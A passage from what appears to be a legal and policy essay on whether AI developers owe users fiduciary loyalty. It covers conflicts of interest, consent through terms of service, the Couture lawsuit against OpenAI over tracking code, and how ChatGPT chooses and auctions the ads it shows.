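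Kolt makes a similar point about AI agents. Agency law forbids human agents to use a principal's confidential information, take a benefit from the principal's transactions, help the other side or compete with the principal. The usual reason is that human agents are self-interested. AI agents may not be, or not in the same way, but Kolt observes that for-profit companies build the most advanced ones, and that they might use a user's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. One remedy Kolt mentions is to presume an agent disloyal until it can explain how its actions serve the user.

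Lange offers the most developed argument that a general assistant qualifies. Developers control how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, while users can't inspect either and come to rely on the assistant over months. Lange accepts that these facts aren't enough to create a fiduciary duty, since employers also have power over employees without being their fiduciaries. He argues that the duty also requires an undertaking, which the developer makes through the product's design. By designing an assistant to show constant attention and concern for a user's interests, the developer presents it as acting for that user and invites reliance. The undertaking is stronger when the assistant is built for sensitive advice or companionship, draws out personal information, and is meant for long use. In Lange's view, a general assistant that someone has used for months, with custom instructions and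 a store of personal context, meets all three conditions.

Lange and the British justices agree that whether the rules bind a developer depends on an undertaking, but they disagree about what counts as one. A good shop assistant is attentive too, so attentiveness alone doesn't show an undertaking. Lange would need to show that users reasonably take an AI assistant's manner to mean that the company behind it has set its own interests aside, not just that they find it helpful. That is easier to believe of an assistant that calls itself the user's advocate than of one with a sponsored link under its answer.

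The answer also depends on which company has the duty. Marks assigns it to the deployer, while Lange assigns it to whoever controls the relevant decision. If a bank rents a model and instructs it to recommend the bank's own savings accounts, both Marks and Lange would hold the bank responsible. If the model had learned in training to keep people talking, Lange would hold the developer responsible.

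### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Lange draws on fiduciary law to set out the order in which a developer must respond to a conflict of interest. A developer that can eliminate the conflict must do so. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, so that its own interest has no effect on its judgment. If it can't do that either, it must stop the conflicted activity.

In the case of the refrigeration supplier's commission, the developer could eliminate the conflict of interest by refusing commissions. Or it could try to neutralise the conflict by keeping all information about commissions away from the people and systems that choose suppliers, and having outsiders check that suppliers who pay don't rank higher. If they still ranked higher and nobody could find out why, the developer would have to stop taking commissions or stop recommending suppliers.

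Lange's own example is harder. Many companies measure engagement, such as how often people return and how long they stay. Lange does not object to training on feedback that tracks whether users benefited. Satisfaction ratings measure this imperfectly, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the ratings mislead but doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Training on measures tied to retention or revenue is a conflict of interest from the start, even if no user is harmed.

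To neutralise that conflict, Lange would separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behaviour. Independent reviewers would check the training, and the company would record the reasons for its decisions and make an identifiable person accountable for them. A financial adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, but training a model partly on engagement builds the conflict into the advice, and separating the two is difficult with current methods. Until engineers can do so, Lange's rule points to the last step, giving up that kind of training, though not necessarily the assistant. How much a developer would have to change depends on how much it trains on engagement.

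### Shareholders, contracts and search engines

The best-known attack on Balkin's proposal is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia. They argued that the proposal would undercut the duties directors owe to shareholders. If Facebook makes its money by watching its users, they argued, its directors can't serve both users and shareholders. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, agreed that supporters had been "a bit fuzzy" about how to reconcile the two duties.

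*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) disputes this criticism, and it seems to be right about the law. The company would owe loyalty to its users, while its directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Asset managers already work this way, since they have both clients and shareholders. Directors may not break the law for profit, and a duty to users would be one more law they have to follow. The criticism is more convincing as a prediction that a company whose income depends on a conflict of interest will look for the narrowest reading of any duty that forbids it.

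Khan and Pozen also feared that a weak duty would look like a solution and breed an "enervating complacency" about the power of large platforms, with legislators settling for promises of loyalty and giving up on tougher regulation. Lange answers that fiduciary duties should add to regulation and competition policy, not replace them, but concedes that developers might set up the recommended reviews and claim to comply while leaving the conflict intact. It's hard to say how serious the danger is, because by Marks's account the original proposal never took hold in law. A duty strict enough to take away a company's profits from user information would meet the objection that the duty is cosmetic, but it would strengthen the objection about shareholders, because it would cost them more.

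Economists of law have a different objection. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1993 that fiduciary duties are only default contract terms that both sides would have chosen if they had bargained over everything. On this view, an agent who gives up opportunities for a client's sake will charge more. Ruth pays nothing, so a developer could say that she would have accepted less loyalty in exchange for a free assistant, and that the developer's terms record that trade.

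But the same theory gives courts a reason to step in. Benthall and Shekman explain that it justifies fiduciary duties where one side would find it too costly to specify and monitor everything the other does, and that most people never read the terms they accept online. The imaginary bargain might also differ for each use. Ruth could well have agreed to see ads, but it's hard to believe she would have let the developer copy her dialysis plan. Lange leaves the theory open and holds only that users are owed more than the written terms provide. Marks would not let a company disclaim the duty in boilerplate. The British justices gave contracts more weight because they thought a fiduciary relationship has to fit the terms the parties agreed.

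The simplest objection is that an assistant is a product, and products don't owe anyone loyalty. Mondaq's *Shifting Gears*, a legal commentary on the car cases, adds the search engine to the waiter and the shop assistant as examples of help without loyalty. Erickson replies that the duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy assistants, and that a system that advises someone in a personal manner on every part of their life is unlike a hammer or a stove. The comparison with a search engine still seems right for many uses, since someone who asks what a statin does has delegated nothing. It is much weaker for an AI agent that negotiates with a supplier or settles someone's claim for $9,000, because a search engine does neither.

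A developer also serves people with opposed interests, such as Ruth and her supplier, who may use the same assistant to prepare for the same negotiation. This doesn't rule out a duty either. In *Kelly v Cooper*, the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, let an estate agent act for competing sellers and keep each one's information confidential, because everyone knows estate agents work for many clients. The developer might have to keep Ruth's $9,000 figure from the supplier, but it wouldn't have to turn the supplier away.

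### Forbidding harm or forbidding profit

People who think developers should be fiduciaries often disagree, without saying so, about what that would forbid. In the passage Solove quotes, Balkin's information fiduciaries must act in ways that "do not harm the interests" of the people whose data they use. Erickson would forbid sharing, selling or otherwise using private information "in ways that harm the user". Both are versions of the harm standard, which the courts in *Regal* and *Boardman* refused to apply.

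If the developer buys shares in dialysis clinics because four hundred caterers asked about kidney diets, the caterers lose nothing. The developer keeps its gain under Balkin's wording and Erickson's. It would probably keep the gain under Richards and Hartzog's duty too, because the purchase doesn't conflict with the caterers' interests. Aguirre and colleagues would ask whether the assistant now had a reason to steer people towards those clinics. If it didn't, their criteria would hardly apply to the shares.

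Lange's standard is stricter than the harm standard because, as under the no-conflict rule, a conflict of interest is a breach even when nobody suffers. It also differs from the no-profit rule, because Lange says loyalty allows commercial interests as long as they don't come before the user's. If the developer had completely neutralised its commission from the refrigeration supplier, it could apparently keep the money, whereas the no-profit rule would require it to hand the money over.

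Only two of the proposals come close to the full rule. Kolt cites the *Restatement*'s ban on using confidential information, which applies even if the use causes no harm. Marks would protect what users disclose from "unauthorized monetization", so whether a developer may profit from it would depend on permission. Either might cover the purchase of shares, if pooled questions count as any one caterer's confidential information. Benthall and Shekman describe a precedent in EU law, the Data Governance Act, though it was not written with chatbots in mind. It requires companies that manage people's data on their behalf to act in those people's best interests and to use the data only for that service.

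The milder wording may be deliberate. A rule against every unapproved gain would apply even to a developer that read complaints about slow answers and sold a faster product, which few people would call a betrayal. But a harm standard requires the user to prove a loss, and usually only the developer has the records needed to do so.

### Duties that no court enforces

If Ruth described her dialysis plan to a friend who had encouraged her to confide in him, and he then started the business himself, she would have a real grievance but probably no lawsuit. Much of the argument about AI developers concerns grievances like hers. Lange writes about how companies should organise themselves, not about what users could win in court, so a judge who followed the car cases and found no legal duty would not prove Lange wrong.

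The moral case requires less than the legal one, because the developer need not have taken over the management of anyone's affairs. It is enough that the developer drew out confidences by seeming to be on the user's side and then used them for itself. The strength of the case depends on what the user understood. Someone who knew that ads paid for the service, and roughly how the company chose them, has less to complain about than someone who thought she was talking to an adviser. A moral duty also doesn't settle what the developer should do after breaking it. The law takes the whole profit partly because judges doubt they can discover the truth, but that reason has no bearing on how badly anyone behaved.

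A court can also take away a hidden profit without finding that anyone was a fiduciary. Mr Johnson lost the argument about loyalty but won under the Consumer Credit Act, which lets British courts intervene when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair. The commission was 55% of what he paid for credit, and the paperwork gave the false impression that the dealer had chosen freely from a panel of lenders. The UK Supreme Court ordered the lender to pay him the full commission, with interest.

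## Can users consent to the profit?

A developer that owed Ruth loyalty could still profit from her dialysis plan with her consent. Helen could have kept her £60,000 if she had told her client about the field and got his permission before buying it. Fiduciary law requires much more than accepting the terms of service, though many companies would say that their users have already agreed by doing so.

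Section 8.06 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* gives the American requirements for consent. The agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every fact that it knows or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. Only the principal can decide that she doesn't want to hear those facts. Her consent must cover either a particular transaction or a type of transaction that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the work.

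English judges are about as strict. In *Hurstanger v Wilson* (2007), a couple borrowed £8,000 through a broker, and the lender paid the broker £240 in commission. The lender's paperwork had warned the couple that it sometimes paid brokers commission. The Court of Appeal held that the warning kept the payment from being secret, but that the couple had not given informed consent, because borrowers like these needed to know the amount to see the conflict of interest. Similarly, Boardman had told John Phipps some of his plans for the textile company, and Phipps did not object at the time, but the trial judge found that Boardman hadn't told him enough.

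The fiduciary also has to prove that the client knew and agreed. If the records are missing or ambiguous, the court decides that issue against the fiduciary. And the client needs a real choice, so judges can set aside consent that a fiduciary got by pressuring a client who depended on them. Ruth can't use the assistant unless she accepts the terms of service, whereas Helen's client could have refused to let Helen buy the field and still had a solicitor.

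### Terms, defaults and prompts

A company can claim a user's agreement because she accepted its terms, because she left a setting as she found it, or because she answered a direct question. Measured against the fiduciary standard, these are very different:

| What a fiduciary must show | Accepting terms of service | Leaving a default on | Answering a yes-or-no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user knew the material facts, including the kind of gain | Unlikely, because few people read the terms | Unlikely, because she may not know the setting exists | Possible, if the prompt explains the use and the gain |
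| She agreed to this type of use | Doubtful, because one click covers dozens of uses | Doubtful, because she did nothing | Yes, if the prompt describes it |
| She had a real choice | Only to take the service or leave it | Yes, if she finds the setting | Yes, if "no" is as easy as "yes" and she keeps the service |
| The company can prove it | It can prove a click | It can prove that nothing changed | It can keep the wording and her answer |

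The evidence that people don't read terms is strong. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a social network that didn't exist. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% of the students missed clauses in the terms that let the company share data with employers and the National Security Agency and required users to give their first-born child as payment. Students may be careless with a website that a university has asked them to try, but the software shoppers were choosing what to buy.

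Shorter notices don't seem to help much. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) asked people about their sex lives and varied how clearly the notices explained what would happen to the answers. Simpler wording and warning labels made little or no difference to what people understood or revealed.

Defaults alone can decide whether people consent. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), asked people who had filled in a health survey whether they wanted to hear about more of them. Of those who had to tick a box to get the notices, 48% agreed, compared with 96% of those who had to tick a box to avoid them. So for about half of them, the answer depended on how the researchers wrote the question. More people might look for the box if their medical history were at stake, but they would have to know it existed.

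In its motion to dismiss an earlier privacy suit, OpenAI nonetheless pointed out that its terms let users opt out of training and that the plaintiffs did not say they had done so, according to Legal Newsline's *Defendant*. A fiduciary could not rely on an unused opt-out, because a user who did not opt out may have approved of the training or may not have known about the option.

A yes-or-no prompt is better, though its design matters too. European websites have to ask before they track visitors, and *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) varied the consent prompt shown to 40 people as they browsed. Moving the "reject" button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The study was small, but the effect is large. Because people dismiss notices they see too often, a developer would do better to ask only about uses Ruth wouldn't expect and to state how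 it would profit: "May we use your business plan to choose ads? Advertisers pay us when you click."

### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

Even a user who reads the prompt has to work out what the conflict means for her. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people can do this. Students looked briefly at jars of coins from a few feet away and earned money for guessing the value accurately. Each student had an adviser who could examine the jar properly. Some advisers earned more when the student's guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

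Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested $20.16 when the student didn't know how they were paid, and $24.16 when the student did. The students who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than the students who didn't know. The researchers thought advisers exaggerated more partly because they expected the discount, and partly because they felt it was fair to mislead a student who had been warned.

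Later experiments on disclosure had mixed results. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people who learned of a conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, since refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when they could decide in private or change their minds later. Ismayilov and Potters put their finding in their title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013). Disclosure therefore doesn't do harm in every setting, but there is little evidence that it protects people on its own.

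How far this applies to AI assistants is uncertain. Ruth probably wouldn't be embarrassed to turn down software's advice, and the software may not exaggerate just because she has been warned. The company's staff might, though, if they felt that a line in the terms had dealt with the conflict of interest. Like the students, Ruth would probably struggle to discount the advice, because she can't tell how far a commission has moved a supplier up the list. In a 2011 follow-up, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that people corrected for biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice next to it. A developer could show Ruth the ranking with and without the commission, but if it can produce the ranking without the commission, it might as well use that one.

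The most encouraging result is in Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014). Advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they had to disclose it, because they preferred to have nothing to disclose. This is a good reason to require disclosure, but the benefit comes from having fewer conflicts. The result doesn't show that clients understand the conflicts disclosed to them.

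### The ChatGPT tracker lawsuit

A court in California now has to decide whether ChatGPT's terms amount to consent. Amargo Couture used ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026 to ask about her health and finances. In May 2026 she sued OpenAI on behalf of everyone in the United States who has typed a query into its website. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by her lawyers at Bursor & Fisher, alleges that OpenAI built tracking code from Meta and Google into the site and so gave both companies private information without users' consent.

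PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims* reports that ChatGPT gives each conversation a short title, which also appears on the browser tab. Meta's code, the Pixel, allegedly copies the title and sends it to Meta with cookies that contain the user's Facebook ID. The example in the complaint is harmless ("Super Bowl 2005 Winner"), but a title could also mention bankruptcy or cancer. Google allegedly received the title with a scrambled version of the user's email address, which the complaint says Google can match to an account.

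According to the complaint, OpenAI got help advertising to its own users elsewhere, while Meta could also add those users to the audiences it sells to other advertisers. Couture is suing under wiretap and privacy laws. She seeks fixed damages of up to $10,000 per violation under federal law and at least $5,000 under California law, rather than the companies' gains.

OpenAI's main defence is consent. Marketing Edge's *OpenAI seeks dismissal of privacy suit as trust battle intensifies* quotes the company's first motion to dismiss, which argued that Couture agreed "by inputting prompts into the ChatGPT chat box and/or creating a ChatGPT account", so asking a question would be enough to consent. Couture then rewrote her complaint to quote OpenAI's marketing, including a report that called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally".

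OpenAI moved to dismiss the amended suit on August 19, arguing that its terms and privacy policy "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). It also argued that Couture uses Facebook and Google, whose own policies describe these practices, and that such tools are ubiquitous (MLex, *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping*, 2026). Judge Marilyn Huff tentatively set a hearing for November 2 (Drecksler, *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit*, 2026). No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

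Recent court decisions are mixed. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that in August a federal judge in California found that the sign-up and chat screens of Grok, xAI's chatbot, did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms. That ruling was about where the user could sue, but the same doubt could apply to a privacy clause in those terms. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that in September another California judge dismissed a suit over voice recordings because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened his account. According to Tech Policy Press' *As companies monetize AI, courts will weigh in*, the plaintiff in a suit against Perplexity, an AI search company, said there was no way to reach any terms at all. That suit might have tested an extreme case, but the plaintiff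 dropped it in May.

OpenAI could win on consent and still fall well short of what a fiduciary needs. A warning that prompts may go to third parties is about as informative as the warning in *Hurstanger*. A user who reads it doesn't learn that the title of her chat may reach Meta with her Facebook ID, or what OpenAI gets out of it. Drecksler describes OpenAI's policies as covering vendors and service providers. Most people would take those words to mean companies that work for OpenAI, such as the outside reviewers in another suit, described in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They would be less likely to think of a company that, if the complaint is right, also uses the information to sell ads to others. Couture also couldn't have learned from Facebook's terms which other websites were sending Facebook her questions.

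In a dispute over giving publishers 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, Judge Stein remarked that ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications", the National Law Review reports. That fairly distinguishes them from people whose phones were tapped. But Helen's client also told her about his hotel voluntarily, and that didn't entitle her to profit from the information by buying the field.

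### Paying with data

A common defence of these practices is that free users give their data in exchange for the service. This has some merit, because most ChatGPT users have no subscription, somebody has to pay for the computers, and a rule that ended free plans would mainly hurt people who can't afford paid ones.

A subscriber sees a monthly price before typing anything, but Ruth never learns what the information about her numb hand was worth to an advertiser or what her dialysis plan might be worth next year. She probably also gives up more value the more she confides, so she may give up the most when she is ill or in debt. The argument also doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's Go plan, whose users pay a subscription and still see ads.

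Survey answers and behaviour seem to conflict on whether people accept the exchange. Turow, Hennessy and Draper surveyed 1,506 American adults for *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), and 91% rejected the idea that a discount made it fair for companies to collect information without people's knowledge. The phrase about knowledge must have raised that figure. More tellingly, 58% said both that they wanted control over their information and that they had come to accept having little of it, so much of what looks like agreement may be resignation.

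People sell their privacy cheaply, but the price depends on who owns it at the start. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers either an untraceable $10 gift card or a $12 card linked to their name, and let them swap. Of those given the anonymous card, 52% kept it, but only 10% of those given the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. Under the no-profit rule, Ruth starts with the right to any gain from her information, and the developer has to persuade her to part with it. Terms of service give the developer that right from the start, which probably lets it get her agreement for much less.

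For the exchange to be fair, users would need to be told at least how the developer uses their information and roughly what each use earns. They would also need an affordable alternative. If ads brought in $15 a year from a typical free user, an ad-free plan at $20 a month would cost sixteen times what the developer gave up. The developer could reply that people willing to pay are worth more to advertisers than the average user, and that heavy users cost more to serve. Both are good reasons to charge more than $15 a year, but they hardly justify charging $240.

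European regulators have faced this question with Meta, which in 2023 began offering Europeans a choice between paying for a subscription and accepting targeted ads. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled earlier that year that users who refuse data processing the service doesn't need must be offered an equivalent service without it, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, advised in 2024 that a large platform offering only those two options would usually fail to get valid consent. It suggested adding a free version whose ads use little or no personal data. Such a version is harder for an assistant to offer, because even an ad based only on the current conversation may draw on something very personal.

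The user must also be free to leave. Ruth can change assistants more easily than she could leave a social network, since her friends don't have to move with her. But the longer she stays, the more the assistant's memory is worth to her, and she can't take back any information the developer has already separated from her account. A developer that let her export the memory and stopped profiting from her old chats when she left could more plausibly say she stayed by choice.

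### People who never agreed

Ruth can't consent on behalf of her mother, the supplier or the clinics. People are often careless with other people's information, as Athey, Catalini and Tucker found in *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017). They asked MIT students for their friends' email addresses, and students who were offered a free pizza were much less likely to protect their friends by giving invalid addresses.

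The no-profit rule does little for these people, because anything the developer had to hand over for using the mother's illness would go to Ruth. The clinics might do better under the law of confidence. English judges can require a company to keep information secret if it knew, or should have known, that the information was confidential, even if it never dealt with the people the information came from. Wiretap law may also help. *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss a claim against Otter.ai, a transcription service that can record everyone in a meeting, including people without an account.

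A developer could use such details only to answer the user. Contact lists and the other side's contracts would be fairly easy to restrict in this way. Family history is harder, because the mother's multiple sclerosis is also a fact about Ruth's own health. And as Barocas and Nissenbaum argued in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), once enough people have disclosed something, a company can infer it about others who resemble them, even if those others refuse to disclose it.

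### When the terms change

Consent in fiduciary law depends on what the client knew when she gave it, and Ruth may have confided things before OpenAI revised its privacy policy in September 2026. If a developer thinks of a new way to profit from old conversations, it has to explain the new use and ask again. A user's silence after an email announcing new terms wouldn't be enough.

American consumer law has produced a similar result at least once. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had promised not to rent customers' details without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting them anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The Federal Trade Commission treated it as an unfair practice to apply the new policy to data collected under the old one. Under the 2004 settlement, Gateway had to get customers' express consent before sharing that data,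 and had to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

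## May conversations be used to target advertising?

Gateway got into trouble for renting its customers' details to other companies. OpenAI says it doesn't sell ChatGPT conversations or show them to advertisers. Advertisers pay for a place under an answer, and OpenAI's software uses the conversation to choose which ad goes there. Whether OpenAI may keep the money depends on which standard it has to meet.

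### From a recipe to a meal kit

Suppose Ruth asks ChatGPT for a quick low-salt dinner for four. One system writes the recipe while another looks for an ad. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It uses these to search its stock of ads, so a meal-kit company's ad can match Ruth's request even if the company chose none of her words. A language model then interprets the chat and proposes candidate ads.

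Working out what someone might buy is harder from a chat than from a search, because people build up a request over several messages. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu et al., 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft for this problem. In the paper's example, a user asks for Christmas beach holidays above 28°C with a direct flight from Heathrow, looks at some suggestions, and types "Anything not in the Caribbean." The system keeps the earlier conditions and searches for ads for the Indian Ocean, the Middle East and Africa. It also uses the assistant's replies, since these can mention a product or place that the user hadn't.

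Advertisers on ChatGPT can influence ad matching with context hints, which describe the conversations they want their ads to appear in. OpenAI checks whether each candidate ad is eligible and relevant, and how likely the user is to engage with it. It also filters ads according to its ad policies and the advertisers' targeting choices and budgets, and removes duplicates.

An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. In the usual version of such an auction, the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest total wins. A meal-kit company that bids $4 and scores 0.9 gets 3.6, which beats the 2.5 of a cookware shop that bids $5 but scores 0.5. The meal-kit company pays only enough to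 stay ahead, about $2.78 a click. The shop could have won by bidding more than $7.20, so the weighting makes it more expensive to show Ruth a poorly matched ad but doesn't prevent it.

A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer with a label. OpenAI says ads don't influence its answers. Separating the ads from the answer makes this easier to believe, because the model that writes the answer doesn't need information about who won the auction. The separation can't rule out commercial influence on how OpenAI trains that model.

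OpenAI then measures whether the ad worked by counting views and clicks. Advertisers can also report purchases to OpenAI through the Pixel, a piece of code on their own websites, or through a direct connection called the Conversions API. In return they get totals, without names or chats. An advertiser can still infer something about Ruth when she clicks, because it can write separate hints for each group of ads and put a tracking tag in each link. If she clicked an ad from a group aimed at people discussing low-salt diets, the advertiser could guess that she had been discussing them. The guess would often be wrong, since OpenAI treats hints as guidance and doesn't match them exactly.

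### This conversation or all of them

Contextual targeting uses the conversation on the screen. History-based targeting also uses what the developer remembers about the user, such as past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to ads. OpenAI does both, depending on where the user lives, which plan she has and what she has switched off:

| User | What OpenAI uses to choose ads | What the user can change |
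|---|---|---|
| Free or Go plan in the United States | The current conversation, plus past chats, memory and reactions to ads if personalization is on | She can turn off personalization, or only the use of past chats and memory |
| Free or Go plan in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, as launched in August 2026 | The current conversation, general location and type of device | OpenAI promised to ask before starting personalized ads |
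| Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Education plan | Nothing, because these plans have no ads | |
| Anyone OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18 | Nothing, because it shows them no ads | |

For American users, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's post launching the ads, lists past chats among the things OpenAI matches ads against and says users can switch this off. So Ruth seems to start with history-based ads and has to find the switch. Europeans should be asked first, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Notebookcheck pointed out that Europe had no personalized ads yet, so users there had nothing to agree to, although some reports described the European launch as opt-in.

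Turning off personalization doesn't remove ads. A free user could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or, under the terms of the launch, by accepting fewer free messages a day. Temporary Chats, which don't use or update memory, have no ads either. Users can see and delete their ad history and the interests OpenAI has inferred from their reactions to ads. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* reports that OpenAI may keep the deleted ad data for up to 30 days.

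OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics", so Ruth shouldn't see an ad under an answer about her numb hand. This rule covers where ads appear, but it doesn't settle whether something she said in a sensitive conversation can affect the ad she sees in an ordinary one a month later.

### Eight months of expansion

OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT to logged-in American adults on February 9, 2026. The first advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 and pay $60 per thousand views, according to PPC Land (2026). By late March, OpenAI had more than 600 advertisers. In late April, it began showing ads to people who hadn't logged in, and by then the price had fallen to as little as $25 per thousand views. In May, businesses could start buying ads through a self-service site and paying by the click, according to OpenAI's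 *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026).

OpenAI updated its privacy policy on April 30 to reflect this business. According to PPC Land, it is the first version in which OpenAI explicitly says it receives purchase data from advertisers. In January the company had promised never to sell users' data to advertisers and to keep conversations private from them. The new policy breaks neither promise, because advertisers are sending the purchase data to OpenAI. But it lets OpenAI connect an ad that Ruth saw with something she later bought, which makes her information more valuable to the company without anyone else reading it.

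OpenAI also advertises its own products on other sites. It acknowledges sharing scrambled email addresses, cookie IDs and similar identifiers with social networks and advertising platforms for this purpose, but says it doesn't share conversations with them. Couture disputes that in a lawsuit over chat titles.

By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users, so this was at most about a dollar a year per user, though many lived in countries without ads. On October 21, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI has since turned to two outside advertising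 firms to find more buyers.

Advertisers can also upload lists of people they want to reach. Cox (2026) reported in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that the news site 404 Media tested the tools with two ads warning users that ChatGPT wasn't private. It used a context hint to target people discussing privacy, ChatGPT's own privacy or current technology. OpenAI's site also offered to accept lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which it would compare with its users' accounts. Advertisers need a list of at least 25,000 entries to target people, but can use a shorter one to exclude them. OpenAI told Cox that it deletes the files after processing, usually within a day.

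The minimum stops a stalker from aiming an ad at one woman, but it wouldn't stop a large lender from targeting a list of past borrowers. Lists are also becoming easier to use. *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a report that LiveRamp, which matches customer records for advertisers, will help them reach their own customers on ChatGPT.

Uploaded lists are less troubling than chats in one respect. When a shop uses one to reach past customers, the shop supplies most of the useful information, and OpenAI contributes only a matching email address. The no-profit rule applies more clearly when OpenAI combines the list with what the user has told ChatGPT.

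In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an ad can start chatting with an AI agent sponsored by the business. Anything Ruth tells a refrigeration supplier's agent about her budget could help the supplier set its price. A human salesman would have the same advantage, but Ruth would meet this agent in the same app where she had just confided in the assistant advising her. A developer that owed her loyalty would have to make it obvious that the agent represents the supplier, and at the very least keep the agent from seeing her earlier conversation.

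### Meta, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic

Meta uses conversation history to target ads more openly than OpenAI does. In October 2025 it announced that it would use what people type or say to its AI tools to choose the ads they see on its social networks. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* notes that the plan excluded the UK, the EU and South Korea, and that Meta promised not to use conversations about topics such as health, political views or sexual orientation. Someone who asks Meta's assistant about hiking might see an ad for boots on Instagram the next day. They would find it harder to connect that ad to their conversation than if it had appeared under the assistant's answer.

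Google's ads in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, are closer to contextual targeting. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that Google chooses these ads using both the user's query and the generated answer. Google brought them to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). *Monetizing Intelligence* also cites Microsoft's account of using signals from conversations to make the ads in its Copilot assistant more relevant.

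The Microsoft system that handled the Heathrow request shows how much more a company can earn from ads by understanding conversations better. Before looking for ads, the system checks whether the moment is suitable for one, and it is meant to hold back in sensitive contexts. During training, its developers penalised it twice as heavily for showing an unsuitable ad as for missing a good opportunity. Yet in a live test it increased ad coverage by 74% and revenue per thousand by 22%. Some of that increase probably came from spotting useful moments that the old system missed, but it also means that a cautious ad system can still put many more ads into people's conversations.

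Elon Musk, who founded xAI, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from its chatbot, Grok. This would go further than OpenAI's system, because payment would affect the answer itself.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations and no advertiser influence on its answers. It argued that when a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with ads has a reason to consider whether there is something to sell, as well as looking for the cause. Anthropic also argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it an incentive to keep people talking.

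Anthropic probably gives up less revenue by making this promise than OpenAI would, since much of Anthropic's income comes from businesses. The promise is not permanent, as Anthropic said it would explain why if it ever changed its mind. In *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, Forrester doubts the promise will last, pointing out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his position on ads.

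### A meal kit and a loan

Suppose OpenAI owes Ruth a duty of loyalty, and it earns $2.78 when she clicks on the meal-kit ad under her recipe. Under the harm standard, OpenAI keeps the money because she could have ignored the ad and it didn't change the recipe.

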